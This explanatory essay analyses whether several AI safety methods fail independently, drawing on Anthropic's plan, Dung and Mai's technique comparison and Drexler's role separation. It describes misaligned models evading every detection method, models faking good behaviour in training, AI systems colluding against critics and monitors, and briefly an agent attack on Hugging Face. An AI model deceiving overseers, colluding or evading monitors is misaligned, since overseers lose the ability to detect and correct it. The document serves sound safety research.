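Suppose each of six methods misses 30% of misaligned models. If their misses are independent, the share that all six miss, e, is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. The last column of the table adds a shared weakness that lets 5% of misaligned models evade all six.

| Attempts that go wrong | Misaligned after a pass, independent methods | Misaligned after a pass, 5% evade everything |
|---|---|---|
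| 50% | 0.07% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 31% |
| 99% | 7% | 83% |

If half the attempts go wrong, the plan works reasonably well even with the shared weakness. If nearly all go wrong, the company will keep trying until it produces a bad model that its methods can't catch. So a model that passes on the second attempt is much more reassuring than one that passes on the fiftieth.

Anthropic acknowledges this selection pressure and adds that its severity depends on how many good methods there are and how different they are. It thinks a developer with excellent versions of all of them might repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening them much, but with only two or three, a handful of repetitions could be too many. If the developer responds to a warning by finding and removing the cause, the next attempt is more likely to go right, but a change that only stops the warning raises the share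 of misaligned models that evade the methods.

In support of the plan, Anthropic says it has seen essentially no naturally misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is some evidence that the methods work, but the company would not know about a model that evaded every method unless it later caused visible harm. Anthropic also proposes having researchers who know all the methods try to build a misaligned model that passes them. Success would show that the methods have a gap, but failure would be weaker evidence that the methods work, because the researchers can try only a few of the ways a model could be misaligned. The plan doesn't extend to systems far more capable than people, which might find ways around the methods that no researcher would think of.

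### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Safeguards that look quite different can have the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) begins with ten hypothetical techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, and if they are perfectly correlated, once in ten. To judge where real techniques fall between these extremes, the paper checks seven ways of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them.

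Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system or, in weak-to-strong generalisation, from a supervisor less capable than the model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal signals that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, people divide hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then train a stronger system on the combined results.

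| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | holds | holds | unclear | holds | fails | fails |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | fails | fails | holds | fails | holds | unclear |
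| AI systems collude | holds | fails | fails | holds | unclear | unclear |
| Narrow bad training spreads to other behaviour | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails |

Two entries for iterated amplification are unclear because Dung and Mai mark it as resistant to deception and collusion in their table but describe it as possibly prone to both in their text.

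The first two columns show the problem with relying on familiar methods. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail under all five of the conditions that defeat human feedback, so a company that adds both to human feedback has three safeguards but is still exposed to all five. By this analysis, debate and representation engineering share only one such condition, which is that good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

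These entries are Dung and Mai's judgments, and they call their analysis exploratory. The entries don't show how likely each condition is or how badly a technique would fail under it. Debate also hasn't yet been shown to work in a state-of-the-art model, so the promising pair may not be available. The most different techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, would be expensive or produce less capable systems, which gives companies a reason not to use them. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for such research because private companies fear falling behind.

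### Different systems in different roles

An organisation can also divide a task so that no single system controls all of it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people could get reliable answers from very capable systems without trusting any one of them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and describes four roles. Some systems compete to propose plans, and others look for problems in those plans. People then choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

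Drexler argues that whether AI systems collude depends on conditions that designers can change. Collusion is harder when there are many different systems with conflicting objectives, when they communicate little and work on one-off tasks, and when it requires every system to take part and a single defector can expose the rest. Good engineering often favours these conditions anyway, since competing proposals and independent critics also catch ordinary mistakes.

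Asking whether defectors can stop a group of agents is the same as asking how many systems have to fail. A false answer that any critic could expose succeeds only if every critic goes along with it, whereas an attack on another company can go ahead without the agents that refuse. Having many agents therefore offers little protection by itself. Many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they were similar, could communicate and didn't need every agent to join.

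Critics object that if twenty systems far more intelligent than people would all benefit from cooperating, their designers should not expect to have thought of everything that might prevent it. Copies of one model might also cooperate without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the others will do. Supporters answer that designers can treat copies as a single source of information, deny them a shared clock and rerun their decisions from saved states to test for deception. They also point out that critics have not shown collusion to be inevitable. But an organisation that relies on these systems needs evidence that collusion is unlikely, and it doesn't yet have that evidence for systems this capable.

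Even systems that never collude can share errors. A proposer and a critic from different companies may both have learned the same false claim, in which case the critic will approve a proposal that relies on it. The risk is greater if an organisation creates the roles by prompting copies of one model. Drexler notes that language models can readily play diverse roles, but telling one copy to plan and another to audit doesn't remove the blind spots they share. Different roles help most when they come with different evidence, for example if the auditor runs a test or reads the original document instead of judging the planner's summary.

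### What diversity costs

The most direct drawback of mixing models is that some will be worse than the best one. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of being dangerous and model B a 10% chance, with a correlation of 0.47 between them. Giving both models access to secret data, rather than A alone, raises the chance that at least one model with access is dangerous from 5% to 11%. If A instead does the work and B must approve each irreversible action, harm requires both to be dangerous, which lowers the chance to 3.6%. This benefit depends on B being able to block A's actions without being able to leak the data itself.

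Diversity also makes ordinary faults slower to find. In the earlier example, a fleet with 50,000 encounters a day and one rare fault made 16 errors in total, including those during the 30-day repair. If five models share the same traffic and each has its own equally rare fault, the first error from each comes after about ten days instead of two. The fleet makes about 20 errors in total, and engineers make five repairs instead of one. In return, no single fault affects more than a fifth of the fleet.

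More safeguards also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent methods wrongly flags 5% of aligned models, about 26% of aligned models will set off at least one. Investigating an alarm may take weeks, and a company that returns to an earlier stage of training because of a false alarm could waste an expensive run. If the company instead acts only when at least two methods flag a model, it will have fewer false alarms but miss more misaligned models.

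Developers can save money by running the expensive first stage of training once and varying only the last stages or the models' instructions, but the resulting models share everything they learned in that first stage. Separate first stages would probably make the models more different, but would cost several times as much. Companies could instead check one another's agents, which would give them different models without training new ones, but each would have to give a competitor's system access to sensitive work.

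Running every model on every task multiplies the computing cost by the number of models. An organisation can avoid much of this cost by using a second model only for irreversible actions, or only after the first has failed. If it uses the second model only after a failure, it should choose the one whose past failures overlap least with the first model's, even if another has a better average score.
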